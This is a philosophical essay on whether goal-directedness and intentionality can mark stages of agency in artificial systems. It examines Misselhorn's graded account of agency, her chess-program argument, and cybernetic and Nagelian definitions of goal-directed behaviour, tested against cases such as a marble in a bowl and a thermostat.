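# Goal-Directedness and Intentionality as Criteria for Stages of Agency in Artificial Systems

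## What the two criteria are and what they are meant to sort

In philosophy, an agent is a system that does things, rather than one that things merely happen to. Adult humans are agents and stones are not. With many artificial systems, it is harder to tell whether they do things or merely behave, as a river does when it floods. For example, a thermostat switches on a boiler, a chess program moves a bishop, and software that runs on a language model can book a flight.

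Philosophers have often used one of two criteria to decide what counts as an agent. A system is goal-directed, roughly, if it heads for some outcome and adjusts when something gets in the way. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief is about what it represents, and an agent is intentional if its beliefs, desires and similar states explain its behaviour. Some philosophers use both criteria to rank agents. Catrin Misselhorn, for instance, places goal-directed agents below intentional agents.

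### Actions and happenings

The difference between an action and a happening is easy to see in everyday life but hard to state. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of papers that shaped the modern philosophy of action, classifies the events of an ordinary morning. The sound of a violin wakes him. He gets up, shaves, goes downstairs, stumbles on the edge of a rug and spills his coffee while fumbling for the newspaper. He counts getting up and shaving as things he does, and waking and stumbling as things that happen to him. He admits that dozing is a borderline case.

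Neither grammar nor causation is enough to identify an action. "I contracted malaria" has a person as its subject and an active verb, but it doesn't report an action. A fire acts on the log it burns, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry, ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a sense that the fire does not. The distinction also matters in practice. Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, remarks that it would be a mistake to dodge a chasing dog the way one dodges a flying ball. One can also demand a justification from a human pursuer, but not from a dog.

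The standard view starts from intentional action, roughly, action done for a reason. *Intention* (Anscombe, 1957) defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that calls for a reason. In its best-known example, a man at a pump moves his arm up and down, pumps water, refills a house's supply and, because the water is poisonous, poisons the people inside. If he wants them dead, each description answers "Why?" for the one before it. If he did not know about the poison, he still pumps intentionally, but he does not poison anyone intentionally. One event can therefore be intentional under one description and unintentional under another.

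Davidson's test of whether a person is the agent of an event is whether they did it intentionally under at least one description. Suppose I spill my coffee. I may do it on purpose, I may tip out the cup on purpose believing that it holds tea, or you may jiggle my hand. Spilling the coffee is my action in the first two cases but not in the third, because in the first two I am doing something intentionally, even though in the second I don't mean to spill coffee.

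An action is intentional under a description when the agent does it for what Davidson called a primary reason. A primary reason combines a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property and a belief that this action, under this description, has that property. For example, someone flips a switch because they want to light the room and believe that flipping the switch will light it. If the light also alerts a prowler, the person has alerted the prowler, but not intentionally, because the primary reason does not cover the action under that description.

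Davidson added that the primary reason must cause the action. People often have several reasons for an action and act on only one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action, Larry goes to a barber because he wants a haircut, although he would also like a cream soda and believes that the barber sells it. Either desire, together with the related belief, would make sense of the trip. According to Davidson, the haircut is the real reason because only the desire for a haircut caused the trip.

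This causal account is the standard theory of action. Its worst difficulty is that beliefs and desires can cause a movement in the wrong way. Davidson himself described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire have caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he has not made it intentionally. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. Several proposals require that the agent's mental states keep guiding the movement, or that the movement stay sensitive to changes in the situation. These requirements are close to goal-directedness in the everyday sense, so even a theory that starts from beliefs and desires may need the goal-directedness criterion to identify the right kind of causation.

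Later versions of the theory usually add intentions to beliefs and desires. Davidson at first denied that intentions were separate mental states but later changed his mind (Ferrero, *Intention*). None of these versions mentions biological tissue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, the standard theory requires only the right functional organisation, in which states such as desires and beliefs cause the right movements in the right way. A machine could in principle qualify as an agent if it had such states.

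### Two ambiguous terms

Each criterion's name has two meanings. "Intentional" can mean being about something, as the needle of a car's fuel gauge is about the amount of fuel in the tank, an example from Speaks's *Intentionality* (2007). It can also mean done on purpose, as when a person tips out a cup to empty it.

The noun "intentionality" belongs with the first sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and to a picture of the mind as a bow that can aim its arrows at different targets. An intention to see the dentist has intentionality because it is about seeing the dentist, but so do a fear of the dentist and the belief that the surgery closes at five. The fuel gauge is also about something but does nothing on purpose, so aboutness alone cannot make a system an agent.

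Ferrero distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of "intentional" as a description of actions. On the weak reading, an intentional action is simply a purposive one, though perhaps the agent must also mentally represent the goal. Many animals act intentionally in this sense. On the strong reading, the agent must understand goals as goals, know what it is doing and why, be able to plan, and be ready to give and ask for reasons. Two people who agree on every fact about a dog can therefore disagree about whether it acts intentionally because they are using different readings.

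"Goal-directed" is ambiguous. A system shows behavioural goal-directedness when it reaches or keeps a certain state from many starting points and despite disturbances. For example, a dog closes in on a ball from wherever it starts and changes course when the ball bounces. A system uses goal-directed control when it chooses an action based on a representation of the action's outcome and of that outcome's current value. For example, a woman walks to the fridge because she wants milk and believes there is some, but would stay in her chair if she learned that the milk was sour. If she got up anyway, out of habit, her walk would still have a clear destination, but she would not have selected it through goal-directed control.

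Ferrero leaves open which of these is necessary for agency. He describes a goal-directed movement as one that has a direction, in which the agent compensates for obstacles, persists for a while despite setbacks, and stops once the goal is reached. An outside observer can see all of this. But physical systems that drift towards an equilibrium can also look persistent, and most people would not credit them with purposes. To exclude such systems, one could define compensation more strictly or require an internal representation of the goal. The second option makes it harder to keep the two criteria apart, because a representation of a goal is about something and so already involves intentionality. Whether intentionality adds anything to goal-directedness therefore depends on how goal-directedness is defined.

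### Why anyone wants stages

A single line between agents and everything else is a poor way to classify artificial systems, wherever one draws it. In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that causes a change in something else, and agency is "virtually everywhere", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency puts it. The sun is then an agent when it causes sunburn. Every machine also counts as an agent in this sense, so the concept does not distinguish a thermostat from a person.

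The narrow alternative reserves agency for beings that act intentionally. How many machines this excludes depends on what it takes to have a belief. If, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett holds, ascribing beliefs is legitimate whenever it yields successful predictions, there is no obvious obstacle to artificial agents. Most defenders of the standard theory require internal states that really represent the world, and it is far from clear that any artificial system has them. Davidson thought that only humans have the relevant attitudes because he took them to require competence in a language, a condition that excluded machines more clearly when he proposed it in 1982 than it does now.

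A less demanding criterion for agency can still exclude machines. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed an account of minimal agency that requires no mental states. Under this account, a system must regulate its own exchanges with its environment and maintain itself through metabolism. Bacteria meet these requirements, but robots do not.

Animals create a similar difficulty for the narrow view, as Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978. The lecture slides *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* reconstruct his argument. The lives of spiders, like those of people, contain both actions and mere happenings, and the contrast between them is the same in both cases. But spiders neither form intentions nor deliberate, so intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders. If the contrast is the same in people, intention cannot explain it there either.

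The argument depends mostly on the claim that human action and spider action are the same in kind. A follower of Davidson can reply that they differ in kind, but this means granting that spiders act in some sense, which still leaves more than one kind of agent to describe. Pacherie (2026) concludes in *Agency* that philosophers who take human intentional action as their model find it difficult to give a positive account of anything simpler.

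If agency comes in stages, the standard theory can serve as an account of intentional agency, with more basic kinds below it and more refined kinds above. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action distinguished at least four levels: unconscious or involuntary behaviour, goal-directed activity such as that of Frankfurt's spider, intentional action, and the autonomous action of self-conscious human agents. The top level roughly matches what many philosophers mean by a full agent, one that can reflect on its reasons for acting. Frankfurt, for example, held that persons differ from other agents in having desires about their own desires. Such desires have higher-order intentionality, as does any state about a mental state, one's own or another's.

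A stage here is a level in an ordered classification, defined by capacities that lower levels lack. Babcock and McShea (2024) argue in *Agency as Internal Control* that agency is graded, but a smooth gradient could run from bacteria to people without any point at which a new stage begins. Stages require criteria that mark a break, and goal-directedness and intentionality are the leading candidates.

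### The test cases

Nine cases, from a marble to a person, cover the range of things to be classified. Some come from artificial intelligence and need a little explanation first.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program takes actions in an environment, such as a maze or a video game, and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over many trials it adjusts its choices to collect more total reward. Some programs store, for each situation, an estimate of how much reward tends to follow each action, and take the action with the highest estimate. Others learn a model of the environment that predicts where each action will lead, and use it to compare possible courses of action before they move.

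A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that engineers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. By itself it only produces text. A language-model agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. A user enters a task, the model writes the next step, such as a web search or a command to run some code, and the surrounding software carries it out. The software then gives the result to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the program stops. Engineers call such a program an "agent" whether or not it has agency in the philosophical sense.

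The nine cases are these:

- A marble settling in a bowl. From any point on the inside it rolls down, overshoots, rolls back and comes to rest at the bottom.
- A thermostat. When the room cools below a temperature that someone has set, it switches the heating on, and when the room is warm enough it switches the heating off.
- One unit of a simulated flock. This is a single artificial bird on a screen that follows a few fixed rules: keep clear of obstacles and close neighbours, match the neighbours' direction, and steer towards their centre.
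- The whole flock. Many such units together wheel, divide around an obstacle and close up again, although none of the rules mentions a flock.
- A chess program. It searches through possible continuations of the game, gives the resulting positions a score, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can secure against good replies.
- A habit-learning reinforcement learner. In a maze, it takes the turning with the highest stored estimate of reward and makes no prediction of where that turning leads.
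- A planning reinforcement learner. In the same maze, it uses a learned map to predict where each route ends and picks a route by comparing the rewards it expects there.
- A language-model agent. A user asks it to find and repair a fault in some software, and it reads files, edits the code, runs tests and tries again when a test fails.
- An adult human, who can do all of this more or less well, and can also say why she is doing it and decide that the reason was a bad one.

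## Misselhorn's graded account of agency

Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher at the University of Göttingen, uses one of these cases, the chess program, to argue that some machines are agents. She works in machine ethics, which asks whether machines can and should make moral decisions. She needs a theory of agency because a machine can hardly be a moral agent without being an agent. Her examples are often everyday ones, such as a robotic vacuum cleaner that comes upon a ladybird and, with nobody steering it, either runs over it or goes round it.

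### Autonomy and intelligence

In *Artificial Moral Agents* (2022), Misselhorn takes interactivity as the minimum condition for agency, following a 2004 paper by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders. A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. This condition excludes very little, since even a marble in a bowl pushes on the bowl and the bowl pushes back. She therefore adds that an agent's interactions must involve some autonomy and some intelligence, both of which can vary in degree and type.

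Misselhorn sets a low bar for both autonomy and intelligence. A system is autonomous if it acts in a particular situation without a human operating or directly controlling it, even though humans programmed it. It does not have to set its own ends, which Kant required of autonomous beings. Intelligence here is "domain-oriented reasoning", or working out what to do within some field, such as chess or the care of the elderly. The pairing comes from a description of the software agent MuBot, which Franklin and Graesser quoted in a 1997 taxonomy of such programs. A system can have one ability without the other. A garden sprinkler on a timer works unsupervised but does not reason, while a program that analyses chess positions for a human player may reason very well without carrying anything out.

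Floridi and Sanders make adaptivity, the ability to change one's way of operating, a third condition of agency. Misselhorn prefers to treat it as a higher degree of autonomy and suggests that the difference may be only terminological. But the difference can affect whether a particular machine counts as an agent. A chess program with a fixed search routine does not learn from its games, so it fails a separate adaptivity condition, but on Misselhorn's account it is only less autonomous than a program that learns.

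Some designs meet the criteria either way. In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (2019), Misselhorn describes a care system that would learn how much its user values privacy, health and independence. It would interact with the user, remind her of a missed medicine without being prompted, and adjust its priorities to hers.

### Four kinds of agent

Misselhorn says that natural and artificial agents stand at different levels, depending on the degree and type of their autonomy and intelligence. Her examples are goal-directed agents, intentional agents, agents with higher-order intentionality, and persons. She does not define these four levels at that point. Her footnote cites only her own introduction to the essay collection *Collective Agency and Cooperation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015). There she is mainly interested in groups, and she classifies individual agents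 because different kinds of collective agency involve members with different capacities.

Misselhorn's 2015 introduction is behind a paywall. Its abstract, notes and reference list are open, but they don't give the wording of her criterion for a goal-directed agent, and neither do her later open-access texts. The wording matters because "goal-directed" can describe either a pattern in behaviour or a way of choosing actions. The reference list includes a 1998 paper by the psychologists Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson, who study goal-directed control, but the citation alone doesn't show that she adopted their definition.

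Her later remarks are closer to the behavioural sense. Her range of actions begins with purposeful animal behaviour, such as a spider walking across a table, and she calls a chess program's behaviour goal-directed because it suits the program's objective. A note to the 2015 introduction adds that adaptivity is already a value for the agent, so even simple agents can do well or badly by some standard. This is easy to accept for a spider, which may starve if it cannot adapt to its surroundings, but it is less clear what a chess program gains by adapting.

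An intentional agent acts for reasons. Misselhorn adopts the standard theory, in which a reason consists of a belief and a desire or other "pro-attitude". In her example, she goes to the library because she wants to read *Anna Karenina* and believes the book is there. This level adds the agent's own view of the situation. If someone else has borrowed the book, the trip achieves nothing, but it still makes sense given what she believed.

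The 2015 notes also say that intentional agents are subject to rationality constraints. They do not list any, but philosophers usually mean requirements such as avoiding contradictory beliefs and taking the necessary means to one's ends. Someone who wants the novel, believes it is in the library and goes to the swimming pool to fetch it is irrational in a way that a spider walking into a trap is not.

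Misselhorn departs from the standard theory, which she otherwise uses, by placing goal-directed agents below intentional ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency explains that, under this theory, action derives from intentional action and depends on it. A being that never did anything intentionally would therefore never act at all, so nothing would qualify for Misselhorn's lowest level of agency.

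*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives an example that supports her view. An autonomous robot may navigate a room and carry out complex goal-directed activities there without having humanlike beliefs about the room. But it might still have beliefs of another kind. If it steers by an internal map, one could argue that the map functions as a belief.

According to Loh's *Roboterethik*, Misselhorn defines agency by self-origination, which is what she means by autonomy, and by acting for reasons. This makes the lowest level of agency harder to distinguish from the second. If every agent acts for reasons, and reasons consist of beliefs and pro-attitudes, then every agent is an intentional agent and the two levels are the same. They remain distinct only if "domain-oriented reasoning" is read weakly, as processing the information relevant to a task.

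Misselhorn's 2019 article suggests what higher-order intentionality, or having states about mental states, might add, although she does not mention the four levels. The care system can weigh the user's health against her privacy, but it cannot reflect on its moral reasons, change them by itself or justify the norms behind its decisions. Misselhorn cites Frankfurt and notes that philosophers often regard such higher-order reasoning as central to free will. In her openly available texts, she does not say whether thoughts about other people's minds would be enough for the third level.

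Misselhorn says least about persons. Her slides for a 2018 talk, *Programmierte Moral*, list four requirements for full moral agency: universality, consciousness, free will, and moral reflection and justification. According to the slides, only humans have met them so far. A person in her sense may be a being that meets all four, but she does not say so.

One should also be careful about inferring the requirements for lower levels of agency from those for the highest. O'Brien observes in *Intentional agency* that the intentional agents we consider are usually also persons or moral agents, and that we tend to notice the features that make them so. Consciousness and free will may well separate persons from machines, but it would not follow that acting on a belief requires either.

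### The chess program

In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* (2022), Misselhorn argues that a chess program is an agent, though not a moral one. Her argument has roughly this form:

1. The program's behaviour suits its objective, which is to win. It takes in the position, determines which moves are permissible and calculates which is most promising.
2. The people who programmed it and the people who use it can neither predict nor control its behaviour in a specific situation.
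3. A system is an agent if its behaviour suits its objective and its makers and users can neither predict nor control that behaviour.
4. The chess program is therefore an agent.

She doesn't state the third premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it. She also remarks that playing against a chess program would be pointless if the player did not ascribe some qualities of an agent to it. This is weaker evidence, because people can enjoy playing against a machine while only pretending that it is trying to beat them.

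Her evidence for the second premise is that chess programs play far better than the people who write them. If the programmers could predict a program's move in every position, they could play just as well. Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, adds examples of systems that learned with less and less human help. AlphaGo beat a professional champion at the board game Go, AlphaZero learned without human games, and MuZero learned several board games without being given the rules. The premise is about what people can do in practice, since a programmer with enough time and paper could work out a chess program's move by following its instructions by hand.

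Misselhorn uses the chess program to answer people who say that the programmers, not the machine, make the decisions. She is right to disagree if they mean that the programmers choose the moves. The programmers supply a procedure for choosing moves, and the program applies it to positions that none of them has considered.

But the objector may mean that the programmers' choice of objective and procedure, together with the position on the board, determines every move, including moves the programmers didn't foresee. Misselhorn concedes that her point about prediction is epistemic, because the software does determine what the program does.

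She replies that humans may be in the same situation. Even if determinism were true, and the laws of nature and the past fixed everything people do, nobody could predict and control human behaviour, at least today. She does not think that determinism would be a reason to deny that humans are agents. Indeterminism would only add an element of chance, which seems to her as problematic for agency as determinism.

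This reply works against anyone who holds that a determined human could be an agent but a determined system could not. It works less well against someone who objects that programmers gave the system its objective. Programmers wrote the code so that the program would try to win, whereas nobody arranged the laws of nature so that a certain woman would order fish tonight. The comparison with determinism leaves open whether an objective counts for less because a designer supplied it.

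Nothing in the reply suggests that being unpredictable helps make something an agent, either. If humans would be agents in a deterministic world, their unpredictability would not be the reason. The woman still orders the fish herself even if her husband knows that she will.

Dice also pose a problem for the argument, since nobody can predict or control how a fair die will land, yet a die is not an agent. Misselhorn can answer that a die does not meet the condition in her first premise, because it has no objective that its landing could suit. But that answer does not cover a machine that combines a die with a goal. Suppose that whenever a room gets cold, a thermostat rolls an electronic die to decide which of three radiators to switch on. The room stays warm, so the thermostat's behaviour suits its objective, and nobody can predict which radiator will come on. By the third premise this thermostat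 is an agent, although an ordinary thermostat with one radiator is not. It is hard to believe that a die could make that difference, and Misselhorn's remark about chance suggests that she would not believe it either.

A better reading treats unpredictability as evidence of autonomy. If the programmers could not have foreseen a move, they did not choose it, so the program must have arrived at it without their direct control. Misselhorn's 2024 article fits this reading, since she calls the lack of foreseeability and control "one reason" to regard such systems as agents in their own right. On this reading, the chess program qualifies as an agent because it has some autonomy and some intelligence, as her general account requires. A program that plays perfect noughts and crosses also qualifies, because nobody operates it during the game, even though its programmers can foresee every move.

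On this reading, an ordinary thermostat is harder to exclude from the class of agents. Nobody operates it from minute to minute, and it switches on and off in a way that suits its objective. Only the intelligence requirement could exclude it, and Misselhorn sets no minimum level of intelligence.

Misselhorn comes closest to ruling on these cases when she discusses the alarm that sounds when an aircraft comes too close to the ground. She denies that such devices really possess agency because their moral qualities are entirely due to their designers. A thermostat resembles the alarm, as both compare a reading with a fixed value. But her reason would also count against the chess program's agency, since its objective of winning is entirely due to its designers too. To distinguish the program from these devices, she has to rely on the fact that it represents the position and compares possible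 moves.

### Functional and full agents

Misselhorn uses the chess program as a model for machines that make moral decisions. She starts from the philosopher James Moor's classification of ethical agents. The aircraft alarm is an implicit ethical agent in his terms, because its design reflects a concern for safety. An explicit ethical agent recognises and processes morally relevant information to reach a decision, much as a chess program does with information relevant to chess. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Misselhorn argues that machines can be explicit ethical agents, and calls such machines moral agents in a functional sense.

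By this Misselhorn means that they have internal states, which she calls quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, that function as beliefs and desires do in humans. The care system, for example, might store the information that its user has missed a dose, along with a ranking that puts her health above her wish to be left alone. Together these produce a reminder, just as a nurse's belief and concern would lead him to remind her.

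Misselhorn adapts the prefix "quasi" from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who wrote about quasi-emotions towards fiction. A reader who pities Anna Karenina feels something like real pity, and may even cry, but does not believe that she exists. A machine's quasi-state, by contrast, helps produce behaviour without any conscious feeling, and it is about something only in a derived way, through the machine's programmers and users.

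Functional moral agents lack the felt side of morality, such as compassion and guilt, and their moral reasoning covers only a narrow domain. They also follow the norms they are given without questioning them. Misselhorn considers this an advantage in a care system, because one that could question its moral decisions, or choose to act immorally, would put its user at risk. Functional agents also bear no moral responsibility, and she believes that agency without responsibility is the central feature of AI systems.

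Misselhorn separates agency from responsibility, which explains much of her disagreement with Kenneth Himma, whom she names as an opponent. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma (2009) defines a moral agent as something that others can properly hold accountable for its behaviour, and asks whether this presupposes consciousness. Misselhorn objects that a machine without consciousness or free will can still be a moral agent of some kind. But she agrees that functional agents are not responsible for what they do. Her functional moral agents are therefore not moral agents on Himma's definition, and the disagreement is more about terminology than about the machines.

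AI researchers also use the word "functional", but differently. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) attributes functional agency to a system that meets three conditions, including the ability to generate actions toward an objective. This is closer to Misselhorn's goal-directed agent than to her functional agent, which has states that stand in for beliefs and desires.

Her distinction between functional and full agents is also different from the four levels. The levels rank agents by what they can do, whereas this distinction depends partly on whether an agent has the relevant states in its own right. A spider belongs at the lowest level, but it pursues prey whether or not anyone interprets it that way. A functional moral agent can handle moral considerations, which a spider cannot, but Misselhorn thinks its status as a moral agent depends on interpretation.

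### The chatbot after human extinction

Misselhorn illustrates this dependence with an imagined chatbot that recognises when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help. She considers this a basic form of functional moral agency. If human life on Earth died out while the chatbot kept running, she says, it would no longer be an artificial moral agent, because nobody would be left to attribute that status to it or to interpret the pixels on its display. The last surviving human, by contrast, would still be a full moral agent.

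The verdict sounds plausible, but the case changes several things at once. When humanity disappears, no one is left to call the chatbot an agent, read its messages or receive its help. The absence of anyone to help might be enough to explain why the chatbot seems to have stopped doing anything moral.

The case of two chess programs left playing each other avoids that complication. No human controls them, and their moves suit their objectives as well as before. Both are still agents if the argument for the chess program is sound, but neither is an agent if agency in machines always depends on human interpreters.

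Misselhorn could avoid the conflict by limiting the extinction case to moral agency. In her 2024 article, she says an artificial agent counts as moral only against the background of human moral practice, and a chess program doesn't need that background to search for a good move.

However, one of the reasons she gives in the 2022 essay would apply to more than moral agency. She says that functional analysis is relative to the type of functionalism one adopts, that is, to how one specifies the roles that make up a mind, and concludes that ascriptions of functional moral agency depend on human purposes and interpretations. By the same reasoning, so would ascriptions of functional states to a chess program. But the inference is doubtful. People chose the Celsius scale, but that choice does not determine a lake's temperature. Similarly, people may choose which functional description to apply to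 a machine, but whether the machine fits that description depends on the machine.

Her comparison with ChatGPT better supports the extinction case. She writes that the chatbot has never come across an apple, and that its sentence "apples are healthy" has only a parasitic meaning, which depends on established human linguistic practices. If the words on the crisis chatbot's screen get their meaning in the same way, they may well count as an offer of help only if there are people who speak the language. But this argument is about meaning, so it has less force for a machine whose work is not to produce words.

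### Quasi-beliefs and the second level

In her 2022 essay, Misselhorn says that artificial systems lack intentionality, but in *Artificial Moral Agents* she allows them states that are functionally equivalent to beliefs and desires and have derived intentionality. The two statements are compatible if the essay denies only that machines have intentionality of their own. But it is then unclear whether a machine with such states is an intentional agent and belongs at the second level.

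Whether a machine can have beliefs, rather than only "quasi" beliefs, depends on what makes a state a belief. Functionalists hold that it is the state's role, so on their view a machine state with the whole role of a belief is a belief. John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. If he is right, a machine can have states with the appropriate role and still believe nothing. Misselhorn looks for a position between those of Daniel Dennett, who in her view makes it too easy for machines to be moral agents, and Jerry Fodor, whose theory of mind makes it extremely difficult.

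Misselhorn might say that quasi-beliefs play only part of the role of beliefs. She does point out that functional moral agents have at most a subset of the functional relations found in full human moral agents. The difference would then be one of degree, which suits a graded account, and engineers could reduce it by building machines whose states do more of what beliefs do. But she also says that quasi-beliefs lack consciousness and have only derived intentionality, and adding functional relations would not obviously change either of these.

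If the second level requires an agent to have intentionality of its own, every machine that Misselhorn discusses stays at the lowest level, and so would a language-model agent that repairs software. The levels could still distinguish machines from people, but not machines from one another.

If functional equivalents are enough, the care system reaches the second level. A machine with a functional equivalent of reflection could reach the third, and Misselhorn does not claim that such a machine is impossible to build. The chess program may also reach the second level, because she says that it represents the position of the pieces and chooses its moves in order to win, which sounds like a quasi-belief combined with a quasi-desire. Her main example of a goal-directed agent would then also be an intentional one, and she would need a simpler machine to illustrate the lowest level.

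## Goal-directedness as a pattern in behaviour

A thermostat could be that simpler machine. It keeps a room at much the same temperature in all weathers without representing positions or comparing moves. If that makes it goal-directed, people can tell whether a machine has a goal by watching what it does, without settling whether it has beliefs. Since the 1940s, scientists and philosophers have tried to define exactly which behaviour counts as goal-directed.

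### Purpose as negative feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that narrows the gap between the present state and a goal.

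In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classify behaviour by looking only at how an object and its surroundings change each other, not at how the object is built. They call behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event, as when a torpedo meets a ship.

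Not every machine is purposeful in this sense. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement does not head for any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but its owner can just as well fire it at random. By contrast, Rosenblueth and colleagues call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful.

Such a torpedo works by negative feedback. It uses signals from the target to detect how far off course it is, and steers to reduce the error. In positive feedback, the returning signal adds to the output instead, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the noise grows into a howl.

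Some purposeful movements are too fast to correct. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly to adjust if the frog moves. The strike is still purposeful because the snake needed a signal from the frog at some point, but Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour that the error continues to control. They divide teleological behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba merely follows whatever it is reacting to. A cat runs to where the mouse will be, and a person who throws a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that people may differ from other mammals partly in how many such predictions they can combine. This classification gives a rough series of stages without mentioning beliefs or desires.

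A machine guided by feedback can still miss its goal. If it steers towards a moving light but turns too sharply, it overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further on the other side, and ends up missing the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with patients with a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

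### Persistence and plasticity

Negative feedback is a mechanism that an observer cannot always see. The philosophers R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, and the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff, looked for the defining feature of goal-directedness mainly in the behaviour that the mechanism produces. Nagel argued that people can reliably tell when a process has a goal without seeing any program that controls it. Okasha (2022) replies in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that this confuses how we recognise something with what makes it the thing it is. For example, a doctor can recognise measles by the rash, but the rash isn't what makes the illness measles.

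The behavioural definition has two parts, which Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, states roughly as follows:

- **Plasticity:** the system achieves a specific outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
- **Persistence:** when something inside or outside the system disturbs it, within a certain range, the system makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome.

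A disturbance here is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. A falcon shows both features, since it heads for its prey from anywhere in a field and changes course when the prey does. The snake shows only the first. It can hit a frog from many positions but misses if the frog jumps after the strike has begun.

Tugby's *Teleology* also sets out Nagel's more formal version. Suppose a system is in some state G, and some of its parts affect whether it stays there. Nagel calls a change in one of these parts a primary variation if it would take the system out of G were the other parts to stay the same. The system is goal-directed with respect to G if, when a primary variation occurs, its parts change so that it stays in G or moves back towards it. One of his examples is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. When the animal drinks,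 the kidneys remove more water and the muscles release less.

This definition does not refer to a wish, a plan or a future event that influences the present. The system's history does not matter either. If lightning struck a scrapyard and welded together a working thermostat, the thermostat would be as goal-directed as one made in a factory.

### The marble and the thermostat

The marble in its bowl also has both features, which is a problem for the definition. It is plastic because it ends up at the bottom from any starting point on the side, and persistent because it rolls back if someone nudges it while it rests there. The thermostat also meets the definition. It brings a room to 19 degrees from 12 or from 16, and if someone opens a window, it runs the heating for longer.

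Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that if goal-directedness is just a pattern in behaviour, nearly every system that settles into an equilibrium counts as goal-directed, including a pendulum in the wind. Nagel recognised this problem and wrote that if all these systems counted, the concept "would not be differentiating, and would therefore be superfluous".

To exclude them, Nagel followed Sommerhoff and added a third condition, that the variables controlling the behaviour must be independent of one another. Within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. His example is the Watt governor, which holds a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine and spread apart as it speeds up, which reduces the flow of steam. If the governor is unhooked, the engine can run at any speed with the arms in any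 position, because the machine's construction, not a law of nature, connects the two.

For the marble, the relevant variables are its distance from the bottom and the force that pushes it back. In a round bowl of radius *R*, a force of about *mgx/R* pushes a marble of mass *m* at a small distance *x* from the bottom back towards it, where *g* is the strength of gravity. The force depends on *x*, so the two variables are not independent. For the thermostat, the variables are the temperature of the room and whether the boiler is on. Physics allows a cold room with the boiler off, and cutting the wire between the thermostat and the boiler may produce one. The condition therefore seems to separate the marble from the thermostat.

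But this compares a thermostat with a cut wire to a marble in an intact bowl. While the wire is in place, the temperature determines whether the boiler is on, just as the marble's position determines the force on it. Bedau makes the comparison fair by imagining that the bowl is smashed. The marble's position then no longer produces a corresponding force, so the marble passes the test as well.

Nagel could answer that smashing the bowl removes the restoring force, whereas cutting the wire leaves a boiler that can still be on or off. But a ball held between two springs would then count as goal-directed, although it is no more so than a marble in a bowl. If we unhook the springs, we can stretch them to any length wherever the ball is.

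Bedau tries other readings of the condition, but each one either includes a pendulum or excludes something that clearly has a goal. If the system needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the band's length varies with the temperature. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies, while a thermostat that controls only a boiler does not. If the two restoring forces must also be coordinated, the kidneys and muscles don't qualify, because they respond to the blood and not to each other. Bedau also rejects requiring a complicated causal connection, because one can complicate a pendulum indefinitely, for example by making its length depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

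Negative feedback is a better criterion, although the 1943 definition is too loose. Rosenblueth and colleagues define it as control by the margin of error, which includes the marble, since its distance from the bottom controls the force on it. But the marble has nothing like a sensor, whereas in a heating system one part responds to the temperature and switches on another part that supplies the heat. Tugby takes a detector of this sort to be typical of feedback systems, and on that understanding the marble is not a feedback system.

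The 1943 classification also limits purposeful behaviour to active behaviour, in which the object is itself the source of the energy. This separates the marble, which rolls back with energy it got from the push, from the heating system, which burns fuel. But being active is not enough for goal-directedness, even in combination with persistence and plasticity, because a candle flame burns its own fuel and straightens up after a draught without being goal-directed.

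The thermostat differs from the marble in relying on a sensor and fuel, but graphs of the room's temperature and the marble's position would not reveal this, because both curves return to their old value after a disturbance. If Misselhorn's lowest level is to include thermostats and exclude marbles, its definition must refer to what produces the behaviour.

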